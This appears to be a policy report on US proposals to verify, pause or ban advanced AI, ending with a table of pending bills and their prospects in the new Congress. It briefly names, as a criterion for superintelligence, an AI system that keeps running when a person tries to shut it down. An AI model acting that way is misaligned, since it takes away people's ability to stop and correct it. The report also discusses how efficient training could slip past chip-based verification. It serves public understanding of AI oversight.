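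An agreement to limit computing power may be the easiest kind to check, because large training runs are hard to hide. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them for three months and roughly 45 megawatts of electricity. Each country could track chip sales, watch for large data centres by satellite and count the chips inside. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips also record fingerprints of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a company's account of a training run against them.

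The method becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁴ operations, 320 of the same chips, which would fit in one large room, could train it in three months. Counting chips also reveals little about what people use them for. The same data centre can serve customers one day and help to design a new model the next, so states would find it much harder to verify each other's compliance with a 60-day wait than with a cap on training.

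Open-weight models limit how long any agreement can be effective. An American law can stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but not a Chinese one, and publication is irreversible. Restricting the leading developers would therefore only delay the free release of models with similar abilities, perhaps by several months. The delay is useful only if somebody uses it to build defences. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework includes investments in protection against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

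The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use, but if a model had to meet them all, developers could build one that meets nearly all of them without violating the ban.

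A ban would spare officials from having to judge whether each new model's safeguards were good enough. It would also prevent any company or government from gaining the power that superintelligence might bring, whereas Amodei's plan would leave that power with a few American companies and their regulator. Amodei objects that people would lose AI's benefits and that authoritarian states might get ahead. The second objection is strong against a ban in one country and much weaker against a ban that both countries could verify, though nobody has yet shown that they would agree to one.

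### Prospects in the new Congress

| Proposal | What it would do about a dangerous model | Would it reach internal use? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Let the government block its release | Not as reported | No text published by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend it for up to 90 days at a time | Yes | In House committees since 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
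| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown after an incident | Only for systems offered to others | In a House committee since July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Yes, through the pause | Introduced in both houses in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Probably | Ro Khanna plans to introduce it |
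| Amodei's five principles | Block its training, use or release | Yes | An outline, not a bill |

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lieu still hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the deadline.

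Democrats will control both houses from January, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

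Some Republicans might agree, since Obernolte and Moran put their names to bills with real stopping powers. Democrats must first agree among themselves. Sanders wants a ban, Lieu is drafting a law on testing and audits, and Trahan is changing the pre-emption clause that helped make her bill bipartisan. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on the core of a final law, on pre-emption or on whether the Senate should create an AI committee. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. A narrow emergency power, perhaps attached to a bill he wants, therefore looks more achievable than licensing or a mandatory wait.

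States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Without a federal law to override them, those states could copy Illinois's audit requirement or go further by giving an official the power to stop a model.

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, it would take time to have an effect, because it gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing inspectors. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, both would be due on 28 August. By then, a company that develops a new model every six months would probably have finished another one.
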